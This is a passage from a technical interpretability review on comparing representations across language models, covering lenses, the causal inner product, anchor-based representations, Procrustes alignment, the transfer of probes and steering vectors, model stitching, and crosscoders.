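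Some studies compare ranked lists of tokens instead. *Silent Alarm* (2026) keeps the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each layer, and stresses that they are not a prediction of the next word. Mazaheri uses percentile ranks to make tokens comparable across vocabularies of different sizes, but finds that the percentiles saturate near the top. With 248,320 tokens, the 1st and 25th differ by only 0.0001. The logarithm of the rank separates them much better.

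#### What the token scores leave out

A full list of logit-lens scores doesn't have to lose much information about h. A vocabulary of 50,000 token vectors normally spans a stream of width 768, so in principle one could recover the direction of h from its scores. The loss comes from keeping only the top scores, and from directions in which the token vectors have very small components.

Those directions can matter. In Oskin's 12-layer models, attention's output was at an angle of 75–96° to the final prediction at every layer, and the eventual prediction became the top decoded token only at layer 9 on average. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive coefficients. These sums captured no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. They then split each concept's vector into a part that such a sum could express and a remainder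 with about 93% of the variance, and used each part to try to change which item a model named. The expressible part succeeded in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%. So the lens captures most of what matters for a verbal report, but two models could agree on that part and differ in nearly everything else.

Agreement at the output doesn't determine the frame in earlier layers either. Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by their readouts, which then agreed with an R² of 0.81. Their concepts in the earlier layers were still 89.7° apart on average, about the same as for random orientations (91.4°). This is compatible with Murphy and Brostow, who compared angles within each model, because two models can have similar angles between concepts even when the overall orientations are unrelated. Oskin's evidence comes from a single-author study of one small architecture.

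According to Barez and colleagues, the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings are noisy before that range and approach the model's output after it. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-Lens, that changes the backward pass to limit accumulated errors and gives cleaner readings in earlier layers.

The recipe also needs a meaningful readout. Murphy and Brostow tried it on vision models trained without labels, using linear probes in place of the output layer, and agreement with language models fell below that of random blocks. I would use token-based frames for questions about words, in the middle and later layers of language models with overlapping vocabularies.

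### The causal inner product

The unembedding can also supply a way to measure lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed one in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They started from the fact, described in section one, that multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix A leaves the outputs unchanged if the context vectors compensate. The outputs therefore can't determine the dot product between two token vectors, and choosing an inner product uᵀMv requires another criterion.

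Their criterion, which is based on meaning, is that causally separable concepts must have orthogonal directions. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The matrix M follows from this criterion in a few steps.

1. Take d concepts, each separable from all the others, and make their directions the columns of an invertible matrix G, scaled to length 1 under M. Then GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
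2. Write each token vector as the vocabulary's mean plus Ga, where a lists how much of each concept the token has.
3. Assume that for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the entries of a are independent. The covariance of the token vectors is then C = GΛGᵀ, with Λ diagonal.
4. Choose Λ = I. Then C = GGᵀ = M⁻¹.

The result is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v.

Replacing u, v and C by Au, Av and ACAᵀ leaves it unchanged. The recipe in effect whitens the vocabulary instead of the activations and, like any whitening, determines the coordinates only up to a rotation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* uses the same construction to put token and context vectors in one space with an ordinary dot product.

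This converts readouts to directions, which section one showed is impossible without an inner product. If u is the difference between the token vectors for "queen" and "king", C⁻¹u is the matching steering vector. Adding it to a context vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by uᵀC⁻¹u. For a separable concept with token difference w, the log odds don't change, because wᵀC⁻¹u = 0.

Step 3 is an assumption about language, and step 4 is a convention, since orthogonality alone doesn't fix the length of each concept's direction. The uniform draw also gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the", so changing the tokenizer changes the inner product. In models with RMSNorm, the freedom in A that motivates the argument is mostly absent once the gains are folded in. In these models, the causal inner product is a proposal about which angles are meaningful, and it needs separate evidence.

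Finding separable concepts at right angles is weaker evidence than it first looked. Lee and colleagues report an objection by Golechha and Nandi that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. At a width of 4,096, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

A later test on hierarchies has a similar problem. In that test, "mammal" minus "animal" was orthogonal to "animal", and the baseline replaced "animal" with a random vector r. But the dot product of ("mammal" − r) with r is about −|r|², which is far from zero whatever the model has learned.

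*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some support of a different kind. SAEs trained on the unembedding gave coherent features after whitening but, judging by examples, none without it. This shows that whitening can help an SAE, though it doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal.

The method also needs concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no such pairs exist for truthfulness, and that one pair may differ in several concepts at once.

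### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

The axes can also come from inputs. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose k anchor inputs a₁, …, a_k and describe any other input x by its cosines to them:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k))).

Entry 17 is then the similarity to anchor 17 in every model, regardless of the model's width. Because r(x) consists of cosines, transformations in O(d) and overall scaling do not change it, so they leave no freedom in the coordinates. A general transformation in GL(d) can still change r(x).

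The recipe always discards the length of h(x). If the anchors span the layer, r(x) and the anchors' own representations together determine the direction of h(x). If they don't span it, the recipe also discards the part of h(x) perpendicular to all the anchors. If the anchors are all photographs of animals, many of their cosines will be nearly the same, and r(x) may barely differ from one vehicle to another.

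Moschella and colleagues used relative representations to join parts of different networks. They trained the later part of a network on r(x) instead of h(x). The early part of another network could then supply its own r(x), computed from the same anchors, with no further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this worked between models with different seeds and different architectures. It also worked across languages, with translated sentences as anchors, and with anchors from outside the task's data. The later part must be trained on relative representations, so the method doesn't directly join two existing models trained in the ordinary way.

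The original paper left open how to choose anchors. Moschella's thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), lists several follow-ups. One starts from a few known pairs of anchors and finds more, another combines several similarity functions with different invariances, and a third applies the method to reinforcement learning. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) learns the anchors and replaces the ordinary inner product with a whitened one. The whitened product changes the symmetry group, since h(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹h(a) has the same value after any invertible change of coordinates, but it also brings back whitening's sensitivity to noise.

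### When whitening and anchors disagree

The two recipes can give opposite answers with just four inputs. Models A and B differ by a threefold stretch of the first axis. Models E and F match on a strong first axis but have unrelated values on a weak second one.

| Input | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0.01) | (1, 0.01) |
| 2 (anchor) | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −0.01) | (1, −0.01) |
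| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 0.01) | (−1, −0.01) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −0.01) | (−1, 0.01) |

All four covariance matrices are diagonal, so whitening just divides each axis by its standard deviation. The next table gives input 3's cosines to the two anchors.

| Model | Original cosines | Cosines after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| B | (−0.8, −1) | (0, −1) |
| E | (−0.9998, −1) | (0, −1) |
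| F | (−1, −0.9998) | (−1, 0) |

With the original cosines, A and B differ on input 3, and E and F are practically the same. After whitening, A and B match exactly, while E and F differ on which anchor is opposite input 3.

Whether the stretch between A and B reflects a real difference depends on the architecture. If the representations are value vectors inside an attention head, the stretch may be only a change of coordinates, in which case the anchors exaggerate the difference. If they come from a residual stream with RMSNorm, no gauge transformation could produce the stretch, so the difference in cosines is a real difference between the models.

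For E and F, the symmetry group isn't enough to decide between whitening and anchors. In a layer that allows GL(d), the second axis can matter even though it is small, because the next weight matrix can multiply it by 100. One has to check whether the later layers use it, for instance by setting it to its mean and measuring how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, whitening has probably enlarged noise, and the near-perfect agreement of the anchors describes the two models better.

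## Step seven: carrying features, probes and steering vectors between models

Using a probe trained on model A on model B requires an alignment map, which is fitted on shared inputs and converts one model's representations into the other's coordinates. Choosing each model's coordinates by the same recipe is not enough. With an alignment map, a researcher can also reuse steering vectors and SAEs without training new ones.

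### The procedure

1. Run both models on the same inputs and record one representation per input at a chosen layer of each.
2. Subtract each model's mean representation.
3. Choose a class of maps, such as permutations with positive scalings for a ReLU layer, rotations and reflections for a residual stream with RMSNorm, or all linear maps.
4. Fit the map on part of the inputs.
5. Move directions and readouts, each by its own rule.
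6. Test on inputs and concepts left out of the fit, by what the moved object does in the target model.

Two language models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so their lists of representations don't line up. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, avoided this by using fixed prompts and comparing only the last token's representation. They applied several similarity measures to 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-J resembled the other models on commonsense questions but not on programming tasks, as measured by Procrustes distance. A map that fits well on one kind of text may therefore fit badly on another.

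### Fitting a rotation

The Procrustes fit is the rotation or reflection Q that gives the Procrustes distance from step five, the smallest value of |XQ − Y|. Since Q doesn't change the length of any row of X,

|XQ − Y|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

and only the last term depends on Q. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with entries s₁, s₂, … that are never negative. Then

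tr(QᵀXᵀY) = tr(ZS) = Σ sᵢZᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is orthogonal too, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which gives

Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose A represents four inputs as (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and B represents them as (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with singular values 8 and 2. Q, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), is a quarter turn that maps A's vectors exactly onto B's.

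The singular values also measure how firmly the data determine each part of Q. Changing Zᵢᵢ from 1 to −1 raises the squared error by 4sᵢ. If the two weaker inputs had length 0.01 instead of 1, s₂ would be 0.0002, and reversing that axis would add only 0.0008 to the error, compared with a total of about 8 for B's squared activations. A little noise could then determine which way the axis points. With 200 inputs and a width of 512, at least 313 singular values are exactly zero, and the software fills in that part of the rotation arbitrarily.

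The same formula works for models of different widths if we keep only the singular vectors with nonzero singular values. Murphy and Brostow explain that the resulting map preserves lengths and angles within a matched subspace and discards everything outside it.

### Moving directions and readouts

A general linear map M from A to B usually comes from ridge regression, which minimises Σ|Mh_A − h_B|² + λ|M|². A direction moves forward, from δ to Mδ. For a readout, we need to express A's representation in terms of B's, which takes a second map N, fitted from B to A. Then

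w h_A ≈ w(N h_B) = (wN) h_B,

so the readout for B is wN. If the relation between the models were exact and invertible, N would be M⁻¹, and this would be the rule from the start of the report. In practice, the two maps are not inverses. If each model has one coordinate with variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.6, the unpenalised regression slope is 0.6 in both directions, but the inverse of 0.6 is 1.67.

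The two rules agree for rotations but can differ greatly for maps that stretch unevenly. If M multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, the direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), and the readout (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The cosine between the results is 0.20.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the effect of using the wrong rule. They fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts, then used the maps to carry probes and steering vectors (differences between class means) for truthfulness and sentiment. To compare steering effects, they set the steering strength so that it disturbed predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount.

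The table shows the results for truthfulness in three of the six directed pairs. A value of 1 means the carried object works as well as the target model's own, and 0 means it does nothing. For probes, the value is the share of above-chance performance that remains.

| Pair | Probe, readout rule | Probe, direction rule | Steering, direction rule | Steering, readout rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
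| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |

Someone who mixed up the rules for transferring probes and steering vectors might never notice when working between Llama and Qwen, but with Gemma the same mistake ruins the probe in one direction of transfer and the steering vector in the other.

### When the map supplies the feature

Ridge regression fits each coordinate of A separately, so carrying a probe w to B gives exactly the readout wN that we would get by training a new ridge probe on B with w's values on A as the labels. If the carried probe works, B holds linearly readable information that correlates with those values, but B may encode the property quite differently or never use it.

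The map can even compute a feature that the source model hasn't computed at the chosen layer. Suppose that layer of A only records which words a review contains, while the layer of B records whether the review is favourable. A linear map from A to B can give "great" a positive weight and "awful" a negative one, so that its output has a direction for favourable reviews.

A nonlinear alignment map can do more of the computation itself than a linear one. If model A stores two properties as 1 or −1 in separate coordinates, and all four combinations are equally common, no linear map can predict their product better than a constant guess, but a small neural network can compute it exactly. Someone who used such a network as the alignment map might conclude that A represents the product, when the map had computed it.

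Too few inputs cause a cruder version of the problem, because a linear map can then fit even random numbers perfectly, as step five explained. Rotations are more constrained, but they can also fit noise. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed representations with equal variance in every direction, the normalised Procrustes similarity after fitting is about

0.85√(d/n),

as long as n is several times d. That is 0.53 for 2,000 inputs and a width of 768.

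A researcher can test for these effects by repeating the whole procedure with one ingredient removed.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pair each input in A with a random input in B, and refit | Whether the map's freedom alone produces the result |
| Replace one model by an untrained copy | Whether the inputs and the architecture are enough |
| Fit the map on text unrelated to the concept | Whether the map learned the concept during fitting |
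| Steer along a random direction with the same side effects | Whether any push of that size would do the same |
| Use the target's own probe or vector | How good a perfect transfer would be |

These controls can score well above zero. In late layers, Murphy and Brostow got a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 between language models and 0.40 with shuffled pairs, so reporting only the 0.77 would exaggerate the agreement. When they steered image classifiers with vectors from language models, the effect was 6.39, and it was still 1.81 after they reset the classifiers' blocks to random weights.

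Random directions can also change behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma towards abstaining, which replaced 44%, 30% and 18% of their uncertain errors with admissions of not knowing the answer. A random direction with the same side effects on neutral text replaced 7%, 9% and 1%, so most of the effect was specific to the abstention direction.

### Model stitching

Researchers can also test a map by running the second network on the map's output. In model stitching, an input passes through the early layers of network A, a map, and the later layers of network B. The researcher trains the map while keeping both networks' weights fixed. Godfrey and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi on image networks. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to argue that strong networks have similar representations. The same year, Csiszárik and colleagues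 restricted the map's rank or the number of its nonzero entries.

Godfrey and colleagues instead restricted the map to the symmetry group of a ReLU layer. If two networks differ only by elements of that group, a permutation with positive scalings can stitch them without any loss, so the loss measures how far they are from being relabelled copies. They defined the stitching penalty as

(accuracy of A + accuracy of B)/2 − accuracy of the stitched network.

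In tests on 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with an average accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10, networks stitched together with an arbitrary linear map and a shift came close to the originals' accuracy at every ReLU layer. Networks stitched with only permutations and positive scalings lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer.

Relabelling the neurons therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between these networks. The number of free parameters can't explain why relabelling works so well, because a rank-one linear map has nearly twice as many continuous parameters and produced much larger losses.

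The linear result is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the map was trained using the class labels. Such training can exploit any information in A that pushes B towards the right answer, including combinations that B's own early layers would never produce. This may be why Almudévar and Ortega found that stitched networks often stayed accurate even when their representations were dissimilar. A permutation with scalings, or a map fitted to the activations without labels, has little ability to exploit such information.

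### One rotation between two seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher McCann (2026) claims that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The paper covers two kinds of models.

One model is a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and a residual stream of width 64. It reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and, at each position, outputs the current bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann trained five copies that shared the same frozen input and output weights, and five more from independent starting points.

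The other is Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a width of 512. Nine versions trained from different seeds are public.

McCann trained an SAE on one seed's residual stream and applied it to another's. The score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. Reconstructing every activation as the mean gives a score of 0.

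| | SAE on another seed, unchanged | After one Procrustes rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

In Pythia, the unchanged SAE did worse than the constant mean at every site from the end of the third block onward. McCann also compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 in the training of one Pythia model. At the one layer compared, the rotation raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73.

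These results show that an SAE can't be moved between seeds without changing the frame. McCann also concludes that features are universal up to a rotation, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

#### Reconstruction and individual features

McCann ran the bracket model's SAE on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94–98% of the noise's variance. The rotated activations from other seeds scored only slightly higher, at 98–99%. An SAE can therefore score well on any data with the right covariance, and a rotation that only aligned the models' principal components might restore most of the score.

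*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives an algebraic reason for caution. Take a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length one, so that it reconstructs h as WWᵀh. Replacing W by WQ, for any orthogonal Q, gives

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

Every reconstruction stays the same, but the latent coordinates rotate by Qᵀ. An SAE is nonlinear and has a sparsity penalty that favours some coordinates over others, but good reconstruction alone still doesn't identify its features.

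McCann's own test of individual features is more informative. It applies one SAE to both models' activations on the same text and correlates each feature's activity in one model with its activity in the other. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01–0.08 without the rotation and 0.25–0.44 with it. After the rotation, 15–51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the site.

A rotation recovers part of the correspondence between features but leaves most of their activity unexplained. A correlation of 0.44 means that one feature's activity explains only 19% of the variance of the other's. Differences between dictionaries can't be responsible, because the test uses the same SAE on both sides. Partial recovery therefore describes the result better than McCann's conclusion that the rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds.

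The bracket models also differ in how their parts work. McCann searched for the permutations, scalings and rotations that best aligned their weights, but the effects of removing individual components still had correlations of only 0.52–0.69 between models. The models gave nearly the same answers, but they were not rotated copies of one network.

#### Is the rotation random?

To show that the fitted rotation R is random, McCann measures its distance from the identity. Expanding the square gives

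|R − I|² = 2d − 2 tr R.

The distance therefore depends only on the trace. Any orthogonal matrix whose trace is near zero has a distance near √(2d), which is 32 for Pythia. For example, a non-random matrix that moves every coordinate to the next position, and the last one to the first, has a distance of exactly 32.

McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and got a p-value of 1.000. The shift would pass this test too, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle and those of a random rotation are spread almost as evenly. A separate check does rule out a simple renumbering of the coordinates, since the nearest permutation was no closer to R than expected for a random matrix.

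A more serious problem is that the data leave part of R undetermined. If a few directions carry most of the variance, noise determines the rest of R, and R will look random however the models are related. McCann notes that Pythia's activations before the first block have extremely low rank. The shared inputs can determine only a small part of R there, yet the distance was close to 32 at every site. A better test would examine only the directions with large singular values and check whether separate batches of text give the same rotation.

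In the bracket models, the reported distances are evidence against a uniformly random rotation. Among the independently trained copies, distances ran from 10.80 to 11.25, which McCann describes as matching the expected 11.31 to within 5%. But the trace of a uniformly random rotation has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and a distance of 10.80 corresponds to a trace of 5.7, nearly six standard deviations from zero.

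The Pythia distances are consistent with a random rotation, but the axes of different Pythia models are probably related in some way. Step two described evidence that pairs of these models match better in their own coordinates than after a random rotation.

#### Decoders that match too well

McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and compared the decoder directions. At intermediate layers, the average cosine between a direction and its best match in another seed's SAE was 0.91–0.93. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders match across seeds while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

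This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models. If the features were rotated at random, so were their decoder directions. Each SAE has 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction would then have a cosine of about

√(2 ln 4,096 / 512) ≈ 0.18.

The decoders may match because all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little during training. They would then match each other regardless of what the models had learned. With eight times as many directions as dimensions, a nearly random decoder can also reconstruct activations well if the encoder adapts to it. This could explain why the unchanged encoder fails on another seed and why the SAE reconstructs noise so well.

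McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised, so this remains a guess. Measuring how far each decoder moved from its starting point, or training the SAEs again from different random weights, would test it. Until someone runs one of these tests, the matched decoders are not good evidence of shared features.

#### Steering without the rotation

McCann also added one seed's steering vectors, unchanged, to models trained from other seeds. In the bracket models with shared output weights, a vector that shifted the reported depth had almost the same effect in the other seeds. Another vector, which suppressed the "invalid" output, needed about four times the strength.

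In Pythia, McCann tried vectors for sentiment, for names and for the size of numbers. Measured by KL divergence, all three changed the other models' output distributions by 1.8 to 10 times as much as the source model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and at one point describes it as a change of sign, but KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show a change of sign. A larger value means that the vector disturbed the output more, which a random vector might also do.

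The paper recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model, but reports no experiment that does so. The failures without the rotation show that the frames differ, but not whether the rotation repairs steering.

### One feature or several

An SAE feature may have no single counterpart in another SAE, even when the two SAEs contain similar information. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output, across runs with different seeds. Matching features one to one reproduced 22% of a graph, measured by its squared size, while writing each feature as a combination of up to 32 features from the other run reproduced 57%.

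The score rose steadily as the limit on the number of features increased from one to 32. Some of that gain may reflect real splitting, where a concept has one feature in one run and several in the other. The rest could come from the extra freedom of using more features, and a shuffled control would help separate the two. Crosscoders, discussed in step eight, avoid this matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models.

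### Larger models and different families

Steering vectors transfer best between models trained in similar ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between two models' unembeddings and uses it to carry steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, the carried vectors had effects similar to those of the originals. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), transfer also worked well within the Llama family but much less well from Llama to Qwen, and the results depended heavily on which layers were paired.

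Rotations often do as well as more flexible maps. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compares several ways of translating steering vectors, and the Procrustes rotation was the best at every layer. Its vectors came within 5.6 points, on average, of the model's own vectors on a score for how faithfully steering produced the intended concept. Linear regression was weaker and less consistent. A rotation has about half as many free parameters as a general linear map, and it can't shrink directions that are hard to predict.

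Murphy and Brostow made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 directed pairs of language models from different families. They fitted each map on the lens vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared how a carried vector and the target model's own vector affected 2,499 other words. The table gives the rank correlations.

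| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Whitening, rotation, then the target's own covariance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The third map uses the word pairs only to choose the rotation, and takes the stretching from each model's own covariance. It performs nearly as well as ridge regression, so the small advantage of the general linear map comes mostly from rescaling directions.

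It is unclear why a rotation fits so well. Normalisation makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it doesn't force two models to have the same angles. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in a small image classifier with another function, the rotation did no worse relative to ridge regression than it had with normalisation.

The maps also worked between text and images, with mixed success. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between two words' vectors in a language model, such as "elephant" minus "dog", and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then added it to one half of a picture containing two objects of the same kind. In 92% of tests, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half. The agreement is less surprising because Qwen3-VL had learned from both text and images.

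In image classifiers trained without text, the carried vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. About two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related classes. The target class rose more than any of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance, so the map carried the broad category better than the particular object.

Probes and steering vectors may also differ in how well they transfer. In Sadeghi and Becker's 12 combinations of model pair and concept, carried probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. The probes kept a larger share in 11 of the 12. Part of this gap comes from the scale. The target's own probes were close to perfect, and near that ceiling a probe can lose a good deal of separation before its score drops much. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept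 65–79%, and a larger share than the steering vectors in nine of the 12.

The maps may account for more of the gap. They explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A probe still works if the map preserves one useful number. A steering vector has to push the target model's whole representation in a suitable direction, so errors elsewhere in the map can weaken it or cause side effects.

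Reusing a probe as a steering vector further reduces its effectiveness, even within one model. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference between means.

Cosine similarity can mislead here as well. When Sadeghi and Becker carried the sentiment vectors of Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the carried vectors had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, although their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of the length of Gemma's vector lay along directions that had little to do with sentiment, so a carried vector could lack those components and still steer the model.

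## Step eight: stating and judging a claim about two models

"Both models have a truthfulness feature" could mean that a probe can predict truthfulness from either model, or that one direction has the same function in both. Researchers can easily collect evidence for the first, weaker claim and then state the second. The table sorts four common claims by what is needed to support them.

| Claim | What it needs | Suitable evidence |
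|---|---|---|
| The property is linearly decodable in both models | No shared frame | A separate probe for each model, scored on new inputs |
| It is the same feature | An alignment map | The carried direction or readout works in the other model |
| It is stronger in B | An alignment map and a common unit | Sizes or effects expressed in that unit |
| It is the same neuron | A privileged basis and a matching of indices | Matched neurons respond alike on inputs not used for matching |

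A decodability claim doesn't require a map between the models, but it needs a fair baseline. Mazaheri trained a linear probe to identify the language of a passage from a model's activations, and its accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on what the prompt asked for. Random guessing would give 0.05, but Mazaheri chose the best layer for the probe, and the same procedure with shuffled labels gave 0.09. Anyone who picks the best layer in each of two models needs a shuffled-label baseline for both.

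One can test whether two features are the same by correlating their activity over shared inputs, which requires no map between the models. A correlation only shows that the same inputs activate both features. They can still affect the output differently, so the claim also needs a test of what one feature's direction does when mapped into the other model.

The claim that a feature is "stronger" in one model than in another has no meaning without a unit. Suppose a feature typically adds a vector of length 3 to activations of length 30 in model A, and one of length 4 to activations of length 80 in model B. The feature is stronger in B in raw units, but weaker relative to the activation's length, at 5% compared with 10% in A. Its effect on the output could be larger or smaller in B.

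A claim about a single neuron makes sense in a GELU layer because the layer's symmetry group only reorders the neurons. In a residual stream, one first has to show that the axes are special, for instance with the kurtosis test from step two. A neuron's index carries over from one model to the other only if both started training from the same weights.

### A model and its fine-tuned descendant

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the natural map between the two models is the identity, which matches coordinate 17 of one with coordinate 17 of the other. This choice is reasonable because training tends not to move a model from one frame to an equivalent one, although nothing in the architecture requires it.

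Suppose a small change of frame moves the weights along a direction v. The loss stays constant along v, so its gradient g satisfies g·v = 0, and a gradient descent step has no component along v. Weight decay doesn't push the weights along a rotation either.

Adam lacks this guarantee. In the earlier example with the gradient (12, 5), the loss is constant, to first order, along (5, −12). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), whose dot product with (5, −12) is −7, so the step moves the weights partly along that direction. Fine-tuning usually takes few steps at a low learning rate, which limits the drift. Reordering neurons is even less likely, since two neurons would have to exchange all their weights.

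The default fails if someone later changes one model's coordinates. For example, applying QuaRot to a chat model destroys the match between its coordinates and those of its base model.

One can test for drift as follows:

1. Run both models on the same tokens. At the chosen layer, subtract each model's mean activation and divide by its typical length.
2. On held-out inputs, measure the squared difference between the two sets of activations as they stand.
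3. Fit a Procrustes rotation on other inputs, and measure the held-out difference again.
4. Do the same with a general linear map.

If the rotation hardly reduces the error, the identity is adequate, and any remaining difference is a change in what the layer represents. A large reduction is ambiguous, because the frame might have changed, or fine-tuning might have exchanged the roles of two concepts, which also looks like a rotation. Comparing the weights can distinguish the two cases. If h has become Qh through a change of frame alone, each matrix W that reads the stream must have become WQᵀ. If the reading matrices stayed the same while the activations rotated, the later layers are receiving a different input, and the model's computation has changed.

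The size of the fitted rotation is a poor measure of drift, as McCann's bracket model shows. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000 of one training run, an SAE carried over without rotation still explained 90–95% of the variance at every site, and a rotation raised this to 98–99.9%. The fitted rotation's distance from the identity was about 3 in the late layers but 10.4 at the input embedding, almost as far as a random rotation (11.3). The input has only nine meaningful tokens and six position coordinates, so its representations span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, and the data can't determine the rest of the rotation.

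McCann's Pythia comparison, described in step seven, showed much more drift. But its earlier checkpoint came only 2% of the way through pre-training, so the comparison isn't a good guide to drift in a short fine-tuning run.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares the base and chat versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, with no map in between, keeping the chat model's own activations only at the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The KL divergence from the real chat model's output averaged 0.24 over full responses and 0.51 over nine tokens near the start. The later layers could evidently still use the base model's activations, which would be surprising if the two models'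 activations had become very different.

### Crosscoders

Much of the evidence on which directions fine-tuning keeps comes from crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary research note. A crosscoder is an SAE with one dictionary for two models' activations. It works like this:

1. Both models process the same text, giving the representations h_A and h_B.
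2. The encoder has two readouts for each feature j, one for each model, and adds their values to get a single activity: f_j = ReLU(e_jᴬh_A + e_jᴮh_B + b_j).
3. The decoder has two directions for each feature. It reconstructs h_A as the sum of all f_j d_jᴬ plus a constant, and h_B as the sum of all f_j d_jᴮ plus another constant.
4. Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ f_j(|d_jᴬ| + |d_jᴮ|).

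A crosscoder therefore treats features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions. The models don't need to share a frame. If one model's coordinates change, the crosscoder's readouts and directions for that model can change to match, as an ordinary SAE's can, so that every feature's activity stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on three models of different sizes.

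Comparing d_jᴬ with d_jᴮ by their cosine requires a shared frame. In Minder and colleagues' base and chat models, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 in one crosscoder, but only 61% did in another that used a different sparsity rule, so the figure depends on the crosscoder as well as on the models. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that almost all the shared features were closely aligned. For a few thousand out of a million, the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they haven't investigated this in depth.

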